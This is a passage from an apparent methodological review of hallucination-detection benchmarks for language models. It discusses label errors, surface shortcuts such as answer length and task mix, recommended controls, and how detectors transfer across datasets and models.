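Other metrics besides ROUGE also agree poorly with people. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six types of metric, including word overlap, similarity in meaning, trained classifiers and GPT-4 as a judge. It compared them with existing labels on three parts of BEGIN, a collection of dialogue responses, and two parts of HaluEval. In this table of results, guessing would score about 0.5.

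| Metric | BEGIN, range over three parts | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.71–0.84 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Q², which generates questions and checks the answers | 0.56–0.76 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue | 0.74–0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Knowledge-BERTScore, similarity to the source | 0.43–0.70 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
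| UniEval, a trained consistency evaluator | 0.43–0.65 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The scores for GPT-4 and Critic use a different formula from the rest, so small differences between rows mean little. Large differences within a row are more informative, because they show that a metric can work on one dataset and fail on another. Critic did as well as GPT-4 on BEGIN but no better than guessing on HaluEval. Kulkarni and colleagues describe all the labels as human, but HaluEval's labels in these two parts record only which answers ChatGPT was told to falsify, so BEGIN is the better test of agreement with people.

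UniEval and Knowledge-BERTScore looked better than they were on two parts of BEGIN. They flagged every response as a hallucination, and because most responses there were hallucinations, they agreed with better metrics on most items.

Kulkarni and colleagues also applied the metrics to new answers from 37 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The metrics gave inconsistent results on whether larger models hallucinate less. On TruthfulQA, for example, the trend in Knowledge-BERTScore conflicted with the trends in Critic and GPT-4's verdicts. Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their Knowledge-BERTScore but improved their ratings from GPT-4 and Critic. Nobody had labelled these answers by hand, so the experiment can't show which metric is right.

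### Judges and annotators also make mistakes

Janiak and colleagues recommend judges over word overlap, as do Santilli and colleagues, who had four people label each of 450 answers and found that judges matched those labels best. But the questions were short and factual, and the judge was given the reference answer, which makes the task easier than checking a response against long documents.

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of this harder kind, TRIVIA+, with human labels. A commercial language model acting as judge matched those labels only 74.9% of the time. The researchers then scored several detectors against each set of labels, the judge's and the human ones.

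| Detector | Accuracy, judge's labels | Accuracy, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with a few examples in its prompt | 93.0% | 73.8% |
| Judge with an automatically improved prompt | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 74.7% | 75.7% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on human labels | 68.5% | 72.7% |

The first two detectors are variants of the judge that produced the labels, so they repeat its mistakes and are scored as correct when they do. They score more than 16 points above SelfCheckGPT on the judge's labels but below it on the human labels. Replacing ROUGE with a judge therefore removes most of the length bias but introduces a bias towards detectors that resemble the judge.

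Human labels can also be wrong. RAGTruth's original annotators usually agreed, but agreement doesn't reveal errors that both people missed. When annotators rechecked 408 of its test responses to create RAGTruth++, the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabelled the full test set in *RT4CHART* and report 1.68 times as many hallucination cases. If each case is a response, the share of responses with a hallucination rises from about 35% to 59%.

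The new labels could still contain mistakes that a language model shared with the original annotators. Yu and colleagues used the model to find responses whose original label looked wrong, 58% of the data, and two of the team reviewed them. They left the rest unchanged after a spot check of 70. The reviewers were also developing a detector based on language models, which came first on the new labels. It also came first on RAGTruth++, which others had labeled, with an F1 of 0.776. Vectara's detector came second there with 0.424, down from 0.724 on the team's own labels. Part of that drop may come from the tasks, since RAGTruth++ leaves out one of RAGTruth's three.

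Judges seem to make the opposite error on this kind of text, flagging too much. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on a detector, used the language model Qwen2.5-32B to label new responses to RAGTruth's prompts. In a check of 90 responses with 220 flagged passages, most flags were right, the main type of error was flagging too much, and clear misses were rare. A benchmark that combines RAGTruth's original labels with a judge's labels for newer models may therefore apply a stricter standard to the newer models.

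### The highest score that random errors allow

Mislabelled items limit how high a detector can score, provided that the errors are random. Let $\alpha$ be the share of items labelled "hallucinated" that are actually correct, and $\beta$ the share labelled "correct" that are actually hallucinated. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that

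$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

The formula averages over the pairs of items that AUROC compares. In a share $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$ of pairs, both labels are right and the true AUROC applies. In a share $\alpha\beta$, both labels are wrong, so one minus the true AUROC applies. In the remaining pairs, only one label is wrong and the two items are really of the same kind, so the detector agrees with the labels half the time.

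A perfect detector therefore scores $1-(\alpha+\beta)/2$. If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a perfect detector scores 0.90, and one with a true AUROC of 0.85 scores 0.78. Random errors pull every score towards 0.5 but, apart from chance, do not change how detectors rank. Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of TRIVIA+'s labels at random, which reduced the accuracy of three judge-based detectors from 72–75% to 65–66%.

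The formula also gives the maximum rate of random label errors consistent with a given score. MultiHaluDet's AUROC of 98.55% on HaluEval is possible with random label errors only if $\alpha+\beta$ is at most 2.9%. If a check of HaluEval's labels found more errors than that, the score would need another explanation, such as the detector recognizing ChatGPT's invented answers by their wording.

ROUGE labelled 92.2% of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open as hallucinations, but the judge accepted 39.0% of all the answers as correct. If the judge was right, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinations were correct, which puts the cap at 0.83 or lower. Yet eRank scored 0.925 and answer length 0.934, so ROUGE's errors can't have been random. On TRIVIA+, the judge's published error rates imply a cap of about 0.74 for detectors tested against its labels, but the judge with a few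 examples in its prompt scored the equivalent of 0.93.

A score above the cap suggests, but doesn't prove, that the detector and the labels share a bias. Annotators make many of their mistakes on borderline items, and a good detector gives such items middling scores. If all the errors were on the most borderline items, a perfect detector could reach $1-\alpha\beta$, or 0.99 with 10% errors in each group. Reading the mislabelled items helps tell the two cases apart. If the detector confidently agrees with the wrong label on clear-cut items, a shared bias is the more likely cause.

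### Relabelling a sample

A few hundred items are enough for a useful check:

1. **Draw the sample at random.** Take, for example, 200 items that the benchmark labels as hallucinated and 200 that it labels as correct. A sample of disputed items would exaggerate the error rate.
2. **Label it blind.** At least two people judge each item from the question, the answer and the source or reference. They don't see the existing label, any detector's score or the name of the model. More people vote when the first two disagree. On TRIVIA+'s long texts, trained annotators were right about 77% of the time alone and 89% when two agreed, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six votes per item.
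3. **Report the agreement.** Give Cohen's kappa between the annotators and between their final verdicts and the benchmark's labels, along with $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With 200 items in a group and a 10% error rate, the margin of error is about four points either way.
4. **Compare the top scores with the cap.** Read the mislabelled items if any detector is clearly above it.
5. **Recompute the ranking.** Score every detector on the new labels, with answer length as an extra entry, and weight the items if the two groups differ in size in the full benchmark. At an AUROC of 0.9, the standard error on 400 items is about 0.016. That is enough to reveal a collapse like eRank's but not to settle a two-point lead.
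6. **Use a judge for the rest only after testing it on the sample.** The judge should be a language model that none of the detectors uses, because Santilli and colleagues warn that a shared model could inflate a detector's score.

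## Checking whether the benchmark gives the answer away

Even a benchmark with perfect labels is too easy if the way an answer is written reveals its label. For example, length would reveal most labels if 90% of the right answers, but only 5% of the wrong ones, were shorter than 25 characters.

A program that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore catch 95% of the wrong answers and wrongly flag 10% of the right ones. With ties counting half, its AUROC is

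$$0.95 \times 0.90 + \tfrac12\,(0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90) = 0.925$$

This program uses neither the question nor a language model. A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 on such a benchmark might have learned only length.

### How errors written to order leave traces

HaluEval is vulnerable to this problem because of how Li and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to write the wrong answers. The prompt included the right answer and a background passage, and described four kinds of mistake: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, being too general or too specific, and claiming something that the passage doesn't support. In one of its examples, "U.S. Highway 60" becomes "U.S. Highway 70". The prompt also let the wrong answer be about five words longer than the right one. Many right answers in HotpotQA are only two or three words long, so the wrong answer can be three times as long.

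ChatGPT's choice between two candidate answers could filter out clumsy falsehoods, but not features that both candidates shared. One HaluEval question asks which city two skyscrapers are in. The wrong answer is a full sentence that names both buildings and places them in Albany, while a typical HotpotQA answer would be just the city's name. The label therefore indicates, in effect, who wrote the answer, and a detector can score well by recognizing ChatGPT's style.

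These traces were already in HaluEval when the first team used it, unlike adaptive overfitting, which develops as teams reuse a test. A new test set made with the same prompt would contain them too, so removing them requires changing how the wrong answers are produced.

*UHGEval* (2023), a Chinese benchmark, questions whether errors made by altering correct text resemble the mistakes that models make when they answer freely. Wrong answers can also stand out by their length. In 15,443 answer pairs about financial documents, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0.

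Training a detector on each kind of data shows how much easier such errors are to learn. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on three benchmarks and compared it with a language model that judged the answers without this fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | How the hallucinations arose | F1, untrained judge | F1, fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | written to order | 0.825 | 0.996 |
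| RAGTruth questions | naturally | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | naturally | 0.694 | 0.663 |

Training raised the score by 17 points on HaluEval and 5 on RAGTruth, but lowered it by 3 on TRIVIA+. The amount of data may partly explain the contrast, since HaluEval has 20,000 items here and the other two have 989 and 3,224. F1 also tends to be higher when more of the items are hallucinations, and half of HaluEval's are. But we would also expect ordinary fine-tuning to produce HaluEval's nearly perfect score if hallucinated answers are easy to recognize by their wording.

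### What PARALLAX tested

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that artifacts of this kind explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They tested 22 methods on six datasets using Llama-3.3-70B, then four of those methods on two of the datasets using eleven more models. They call four of the datasets "teacher-forced" because the input includes an answer prepared in advance. They write that in the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model answered freely and its answers were labeled afterwards.

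Their own probe has the same name, DRIFT, as the unrelated method by Bhatnagar and colleagues. It averages the hidden states over an answer at four layers and records the differences between each pair of averages. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, turns these differences into a score. The table shows some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu (medical) | TruthfulQA | Legal questions | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
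|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | not given | 0.77 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance over ten answers | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

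The most direct test of the argument kept HaluEval's questions but had the model write its own answers instead of using the prepared ones. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the drop to the loss of the artifact. That is plausible, but other differences may have contributed. The new answers needed new labels, and the paper doesn't describe the labeling method. A model's own mistakes may also be harder to spot than falsehoods written on request.

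### A control that knows the right answer

The text-similarity control converts each answer into a list of word counts, gives rare words more weight, and measures how closely two lists match. The formula in the paper compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer:

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Taken literally, this gives the right and wrong answers to each question the same score, so the AUROC would be 0.5. To reach 0.98, the control presumably compared each candidate answer with the reference. In HaluEval the right answer is the reference, so it matches perfectly and any differently worded answer scores lower. The control would therefore do well even if ChatGPT had left no traces in the wrong answers. For example, it could reject "Labour Party" for sharing no words with "Conservative", but only because it was given "Conservative"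 as the right answer.

A deployed detector has no reference answer, so the control's 0.98 doesn't show that a detector could score that high from wording alone. A classifier given only the candidate answers would provide better evidence.

Li and colleagues showed language models one answer at a time when they tested them on HaluEval, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu also write that the benchmark puts the right and wrong answers in the same prompt. MultiHaluDet reads a question with a single candidate answer too, so detectors like this aren't comparing two answers in the prompt.

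### How HaluBench's answers were made

HaluBench matters to the argument because, among benchmarks with supposedly freely generated answers, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe does best on it. They describe its items as freely generated and labelled by an automated judge. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) similarly describes them as real-world model responses.

Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), who created the benchmark, describe it differently in *Lynx*. They took 10,000 of its roughly 14,900 items from HaluEval and another 4,000 from four question-answering datasets on finance, medicine and general reading. Half of those 4,000 keep the original answer. For the other half, they prompted GPT-4o to change the right answer subtly so that it was wrong but still looked valid. Only the 900 items from RAGTruth, about 6% of the total, contain answers that models wrote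 while trying to answer correctly.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 HaluBench items. If they drew them in proportion to the sources, about two thirds came from HaluEval, which they had set aside as contaminated. The probe's 0.91 therefore isn't evidence that it can detect errors in free answers. On HaluBench, the probe scored 0.896 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.900 with a 72-billion-parameter one. This is consistent with much of the signal being in the text, where a small model can pick it up as well as a large one.

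The answers altered for HaluBench may be better made than HaluEval's. Nomic and Patronus' *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings* mapped HaluBench's answers by similarity of meaning, ignoring the questions and passages. Answers with the same label clustered together only in the part of HaluBench taken from HaluEval. This was a visual check, and Patronus, which built HaluBench, had an interest in the outcome.

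Ravi and colleagues' own detector, Lynx, may have learned to recognize subtler traces of GPT-4o's alterations. It is a version of Llama-3-70B fine-tuned on 2,400 examples, half of them deliberately altered. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 8 to 17 points on the four parts of the benchmark with GPT-4o's alterations but lowered it from 83.8% to 80.2% on RAGTruth. Marking every RAGTruth response as free of hallucinations would have scored 82.2%, since 740 of the 900 contain none. Lynx also trained on questions from three of the four altered datasets, which could explain some of its gains.

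### Results that disagree

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained their probe on each dataset and tested it on all six. The last row adds the score from their main results for a probe trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | **0.640** | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
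| MedHallu | 0.489 | **0.401** | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | **0.595** | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | **0.478** | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | **0.437** | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | **0.804** |
| Main results, same dataset | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Of the 30 scores on a dataset the probe hadn't trained on, 21 are between 0.45 and 0.55. These low scores can't show much about transfer, because the probe's scores for training and testing on the same dataset (in bold) are also well below the main results on several datasets. On HaluEval, the probe gets 0.640 here but 0.96 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why.

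The best transfer, 0.725, is from HaluEval to HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say this is because the two belong to the same type, although they classify one as teacher-forced and the other as live-generation. A simpler explanation is that most of HaluBench comes from HaluEval. But that can't fully explain the result, because transfer in the other direction is only 0.560.

Other numbers in the paper also conflict:

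- The introduction and conclusion put every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. The main results include 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM, another probe.
- A figure gives the text-similarity control as about 0.50 on the two live-generation datasets. The main results give 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth. By the paper's own measure, HaluBench has stronger surface cues than MedHallu or TruthfulQA.
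- A table meant to verify the high scores gives the probe 0.91 on HaluEval and 0.89 on MedHallu, where the main results have 0.96 and 0.55.
- The paper calls TruthfulQA teacher-forced in the main text and live-generation in the appendix.

The 0.78 matters most, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu present RAGTruth as an unsolved problem for methods that read hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe scored 0.894 on RAGTruth with 15,090 training examples. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth responses and trained on 400 of them. Their classifier had 49,164 inputs, so with that few examples their probe could easily have missed a real signal.

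### Which conclusions survive

The case against HaluEval holds without PARALLAX, because the construction prompt, Nomic and Patronus's map of answers, and Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning result all support it. A score of 0.98 on HaluEval's prepared answers is weak evidence that a detector can recognize hallucinations, even if no one has tuned the detector on the test set.

Detectors also likely lose much of their advantage when models write the answers themselves, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

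Comparisons between similar probes are also fairly reliable, since the probes are all tested on the same items. Across the twelve models, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe and SAPLMA, from 2023, both averaged 0.879 on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA scored higher, at 0.706 to 0.669. The newer design therefore brought no clear gain, even if both probes partly detect a shortcut.

The paper's claim that most established detectors perform near chance is much weaker. It reports a score of 0.54 for SAPLMA on HaluEval, while Alvi and colleagues report 89.4% with Mistral-7B and 87.0% with LLaMA2-7B. If HaluEval is full of surface cues, a working probe should be able to use them. The low score could mean that Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own implementation of SAPLMA didn't work properly on this dataset, a problem similar to the badly tuned baselines described earlier. They also reimplemented MIND, so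 a low score for it may have the same cause.

### Seven criteria for a sound benchmark

Chen and colleagues set out what a hallucination benchmark should have:

1. hallucinations that arise naturally, while a model is trying to answer;
2. test labels that people have verified;
3. useful tasks with long source texts, where errors are hard to spot;
4. training labels with realistic mistakes, like those that developers have to work with;
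5. both statements that contradict the source and statements that the source doesn't support;
6. outputs from several language models;
7. several subject areas.

They compared 23 existing benchmarks with this list, and none met all seven criteria. They regard the first two as essential, and HaluEval's question-answering part meets neither. The benchmarks failed the fourth most often, as none came with realistic faulty labels for training. Only five were based on retrieved documents, and those had much shorter source texts than TRIVIA+, the benchmark Chen and colleagues built to meet the list. Every detector they tested on TRIVIA+ did worse when the source text was longer than 5,000 characters. The fine-tuned model's F1, for example, fell from 0.725 on the shortest texts to 0.504 on the longest.

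TRIVIA+ may also be biased. To find more hallucinations for their annotators, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference. This could leave out subtle errors that repeat most of the right answer. When they checked for an effect, detectors' AUROCs differed by at most 0.05 between levels of overlap.

None of the seven criteria requires a test for shortcuts, although natural errors can create them too. For example, a model may hallucinate mostly on one subject or in its longest answers. A benchmark that meets all seven criteria therefore still needs the following controls.

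### Four controls to run

The **text-only** check trains a simple classifier on the answers alone, using the same training and test items as the detector. Counts of words and short phrases are good inputs to start with. Sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, make a stronger baseline, but the model that produces them may encode some facts, so a high score is harder to interpret. The result is worrying if the classifier scores close to the detector. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use a margin of 0.05, which is reasonable if the classifier isn't given the reference. If the classifier scores above 0.95, no detector can beat it by that margin, and the benchmark can't show whether a detector has any further skill.

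A close match doesn't prove that the detector uses the same cues. A better test uses items whose wording points to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran this kind of test on probes that identify which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes identified the targeted property 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on phrases or embeddings.

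A **length-only check** ranks the answers by their number of characters and computes the AUROC. A value far from 0.5 in either direction calls for a closer look, but it doesn't always mean the benchmark is flawed. In *HalluCXR* (2026), length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782 when models wrote freely about chest X-rays, but the AUROC was only 0.449 when they gave short answers to targeted questions. Where length is a real signal, a detector should at least score higher than length alone.

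The detector should also work on answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides outputs into four equal groups by length and reports AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.980 within them. A detector that scores well overall but near 0.5 within each group is mostly measuring length. Benchmarks that label reasoning steps need the same check for step position.

A question-only check trains a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the model's answer will be wrong. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several reasons why this can work. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, so the classifier can predict errors by recognizing the subject. Questions with two possible answers are easier to get right by guessing. Some reference lists are incomplete. One gives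 only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as wrong. The paper subtracts the question-only score from the full score to estimate how much a detector learns from the model's own state.

A question-only score well above 0.5 means that part of the detector's score comes from identifying hard questions. That part can be useful to an operator but may disappear when the mix of questions changes. On HaluEval's prepared pairs, the question-only score should be 0.5, because each question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. That balance is lost when models write their own answers to HaluEval's questions, and Seo and colleagues list HaluEval among the datasets where question type predicts errors. Some of the 0.62 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe scored on freely written answers could therefore come from the questions.

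**Shuffled labels.** The evaluator assigns the labels at random before splitting the data, repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of layer and settings, and scores the detector on the shuffled test labels. Over about 30 such runs with 500 test items, the average score should be within about 0.01 of 0.5. A higher average means the test labels influenced the detector, for example because test items got into the training data or because the team chose the layer by its test score. This control can't reveal shortcuts, since shuffling also breaks any link between wording and labels.

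A label-shuffling test must retrain the detector on the shuffled labels to show whether the benchmark gives the answer away. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled only the test labels and left the trained probes unchanged. Under this procedure, any fixed set of detector scores gives an average result of 0.5, even if the detector had been trained on the test items, so their results of 0.495 to 0.502 couldn't have revealed a problem.

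## Testing detectors on other datasets and other language models

The controls in the previous section test for giveaways within one benchmark. Testing a detector on data it wasn't built on is another way to find out whether it relies on them. Published scores from such tests range from chance to above 0.9. The high scores mostly come from pairs of datasets with similar questions and errors, although the choice of method also matters.

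### What each kind of test can show

The easiest test uses new items from the same dataset. A good score rules out memorization of individual items but not shortcuts.

The new items can also overlap with the training items in content. In ScientistQA, for example, a language model has to choose which of two scientists fits a description, and each scientist appears in several questions. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) compared a random split of the questions with one that kept all questions about a person together. In six comparisons, AUROC was higher with the random split, by 14 to 22 points for a probe on hidden states and by 1 to 5 points for the paper's own detector. Some of the increase may be because one procedure used cross-validation and the other a single split.

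A harder test is to train the detector on one dataset and apply it unchanged to another. A shortcut that exists only in the first dataset then stops helping. A high score is convincing only if the two datasets have no shortcut in common, which rules out pairs like HaluEval and HaluBench. A low score may mean either that the detector learned a shortcut or that the two datasets define hallucination differently. For example, RAGTruth counts a true detail as a hallucination if it is missing from the source, while a TriviaQA test counts only wrong answers.

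Switching to another language model affects detectors differently, depending on what they read. A probe that reads the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer receives entirely new inputs. *CHORD* (2026) describes a pilot study that moved three kinds of trained detector between three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The detectors worked well on the model they were trained on but fell to nearly chance on the others, even though all three models' hidden states have the same length. This is unsurprising because each model learns its own internal representation during training, so the 500th number in one model's hidden state has no fixed relation to the 500th in another's. Such probes therefore need retraining for each model, but the result doesn't show that errors leave no signal in the hidden states.

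A detector avoids this problem if it uses only the text, or the hidden states of one fixed model that processes every language model's answers. Rathmayr and colleagues used the second approach, and a single probe scored between 0.858 and 0.934 on the six language models in RAGTruth. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, trained detectors on errors inserted by one language model and tested them on errors inserted by two others. F1 generally changed by less than 0.05. But all three models followed the same instructions for inserting errors, so any traces of those instructions would be in both the training and test sets.

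Live use is the hardest test, because errors may be rare and nobody has labelled them. *HalluPeer* comes close to it with 1,161 real reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in which annotators found 20 errors by the reviewers. A detector trained only on errors inserted into reviews for another conference caught all 20. It also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 252 false alarms, so only one flag in 14 was right. Because there were only 20 errors to find, its true catch rate could be as low as 83%.

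### How a mix of tasks raised scores on RAGTruth

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a shortcut behind some of the leading results on RAGTruth. The corpus combines question answering, news summarization, and data-to-text, in which a model describes a business from structured data. Models hallucinate far more often on data-to-text, so a detector can score well by recognizing the task.

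The team tested this with a classifier that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. For LLaMA-2-7B, the test set has 150 responses per task, and the paper's results imply that 123 of the data-to-text responses contain hallucinations, compared with 52 of the answers and 51 of the summaries. The classifier therefore catches 123 of 226 hallucinations and wrongly flags 27 of 224 correct responses. With ties counting half, its score is

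$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac12\left(\frac{123}{226} - \frac{27}{224}\right) \approx 0.712$$

The published scores of real detectors were hardly better. SAPLMA scored 0.704, and two versions of ReDeEP, the leading method, scored 0.733 and 0.746. ReDeEP combines measures of how much the model attends to the source text and how much its stored knowledge changes its predictions.

Dubanowska and colleagues then scored each task separately. The table shows AUROCs for LLaMA-2-7B from their own runs.

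| Detector | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.548 | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Simple linear probe | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

Every detector does better on the combined data than on any single task. This is possible because about 73% of the pairs used to compute the combined AUROC compare responses from two different tasks. Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose AUROC partly because it is unaffected by class imbalance. The overall share of wrong outputs doesn't affect it, but pooling groups with different error rates can.

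When the tasks are scored separately, the linear probe does at least as well as ReDeEP. Across other language models and datasets, no method was consistently best. The scores for single tasks are imprecise. Data-to-text has only 27 correct responses, so the standard error for that task is about 0.06, and ReDeEP's score of 0.395 is compatible with chance.

Another probe used the hidden states to identify data-to-text prompts and made no errors. Any white-box detector therefore has access to this information, though a given detector may not use it. Pooling doesn't explain every high score on RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues found that differences in error rates between pooled groups accounted for only 0.028 of the 0.894 AUROC they reported.

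### Near-chance scores on SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD's reading-comprehension questions. With LLaMA-2-7B, SAPLMA scored 0.552, ReDeEP 0.516 and the linear probe 0.514.

Even a method that needs no training, such as ReDeEP, can depend heavily on the dataset used to tune its settings. On Dolly, another dataset of answers based on documents, ReDeEP scored 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

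The mix of tasks can't be the only reason for the failure on SQuAD, because a linear probe trained only on RAGTruth's question answering did no better, at 0.509. But this probe scored only 0.572 on RAGTruth's own questions, so it had learned little that could transfer. The team had kept the layer that worked best on the three tasks together, and the probe had fewer than 1,000 training responses. The experiment is good evidence that training on RAGTruth in this way doesn't produce a general detector, but weaker evidence that hidden states contain no general signal. Dubanowska and colleagues acknowledge that new methods or a narrower definition of hallucination could lead to a different conclusion.

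### Errors that follow a plausible pattern

Some errors may be hard to detect whatever the training data. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examines false answers that fit a statistical pattern, such as assuming that someone whose surname ends in "-kov" was born in Russia.

The researchers invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, including birth city and employer, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. They tested five kinds of detector, including perplexity, two measures of entropy and a linear probe. Some worked well at $\rho = 0$, but their AUROCs fell sharply as $\rho$ rose, and at $\rho = 0.9$ most detectors were no longer useful. The same happened when they taught the invented facts to an existing model with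 1.7 billion parameters.

When surnames carry no information, a model has no basis for an answer about an unfamiliar person, and a detector can spot its guess from its uncertainty. When surnames strongly predict the answer, the model follows the pattern and answers confidently. At $\rho = 0.9$ that answer is usually right, and nothing in the model or the question can show that an unfamiliar person is one of the exceptions. Wang, Dong and colleagues also proved, for a simplified type of model, that any version that generalizes well has to learn such patterns. A model that only memorized its training examples would be easy to check but could answer almost no questions about new cases.

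To get evidence from real models, they used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured how often the things named in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as the things named in the model's answer, and sorted the questions into five groups by this overlap. As overlap increased, models including GPT-5 rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently. Detectors for two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, got steadily worse, and most barely beat chance in the group with the most overlap.

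The five groups could differ in other ways, such as how well known their subjects are, so the SimpleQA result alone doesn't establish the cause. The surname experiment is stronger evidence of the cause because only $\rho$ changed. If the effect is real, a detector's score will drop on any dataset with more errors of this kind, even if the detector has learned no shortcut and nobody has overfitted it.

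### Published scores and reruns

Li and colleagues trained the supervised detectors afresh on each dataset, so OpenHalDet doesn't test transfer between datasets. It shows how well a method's scores hold up when another team runs it with different language models. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models, in per cent. The earlier scores for HaloScope and semantic entropy come from runs by Bhatnagar and colleagues on three language models. The other earlier scores come from MultiHaluDet's comparison table, which lists EigenScore as INSIDE. The OpenHalDet ranges cover five models.

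| Detector | TriviaQA, earlier | TriviaQA, OpenHalDet | HaluEval, earlier | HaluEval, OpenHalDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 70.1–86.5 | 54.0–59.4 | – | 54.9–66.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 76.1–81.2 | 70.2–79.1 | – | 61.3–74.1 |
| EigenScore | 81.3–81.7 | 72.4–79.8 | 74.5–76.0 | 64.4–79.0 |
| SAPLMA | 80.0–84.1 | 82.7–91.7 | 87.0–89.4 | 67.5–85.6 |
| MIND | 79.4–84.5 | 86.0–89.5 | 86.1–94.5 | 78.9–86.6 |

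SAPLMA and MIND scored higher on TriviaQA in the rerun and mostly lower on HaluEval, which suggests that overfitting had not inflated all the earlier scores. The drop on HaluEval fits the shortcut explanation, because in OpenHalDet the language models wrote their own answers, without ChatGPT's telltale wording. MIND may have improved on TriviaQA because Li and colleagues trained it on correctness labels, while the original version uses automatic labels.

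An error in the rerun could explain HaloScope's collapse, which looks like the clearest case of a score that didn't hold up. On nine of the 17 datasets, OpenHalDet reports the same AUROC for HaloScope, to two decimal places, with two different Llama models. The two models would have written different answers, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other.

OpenHalDet also slightly inflates the scores of weak detectors. Li and colleagues used the test set to decide whether a high score should mean "wrong" or "right", so no AUROC can fall below 50%. Under this rule, a detector that scored TruthfulQA's roughly 163 test answers at random would average about 54%. HaloScope scored between 54% and 61% there, compared with the 79% its developers reported as their main result with LLaMA-2-7B.

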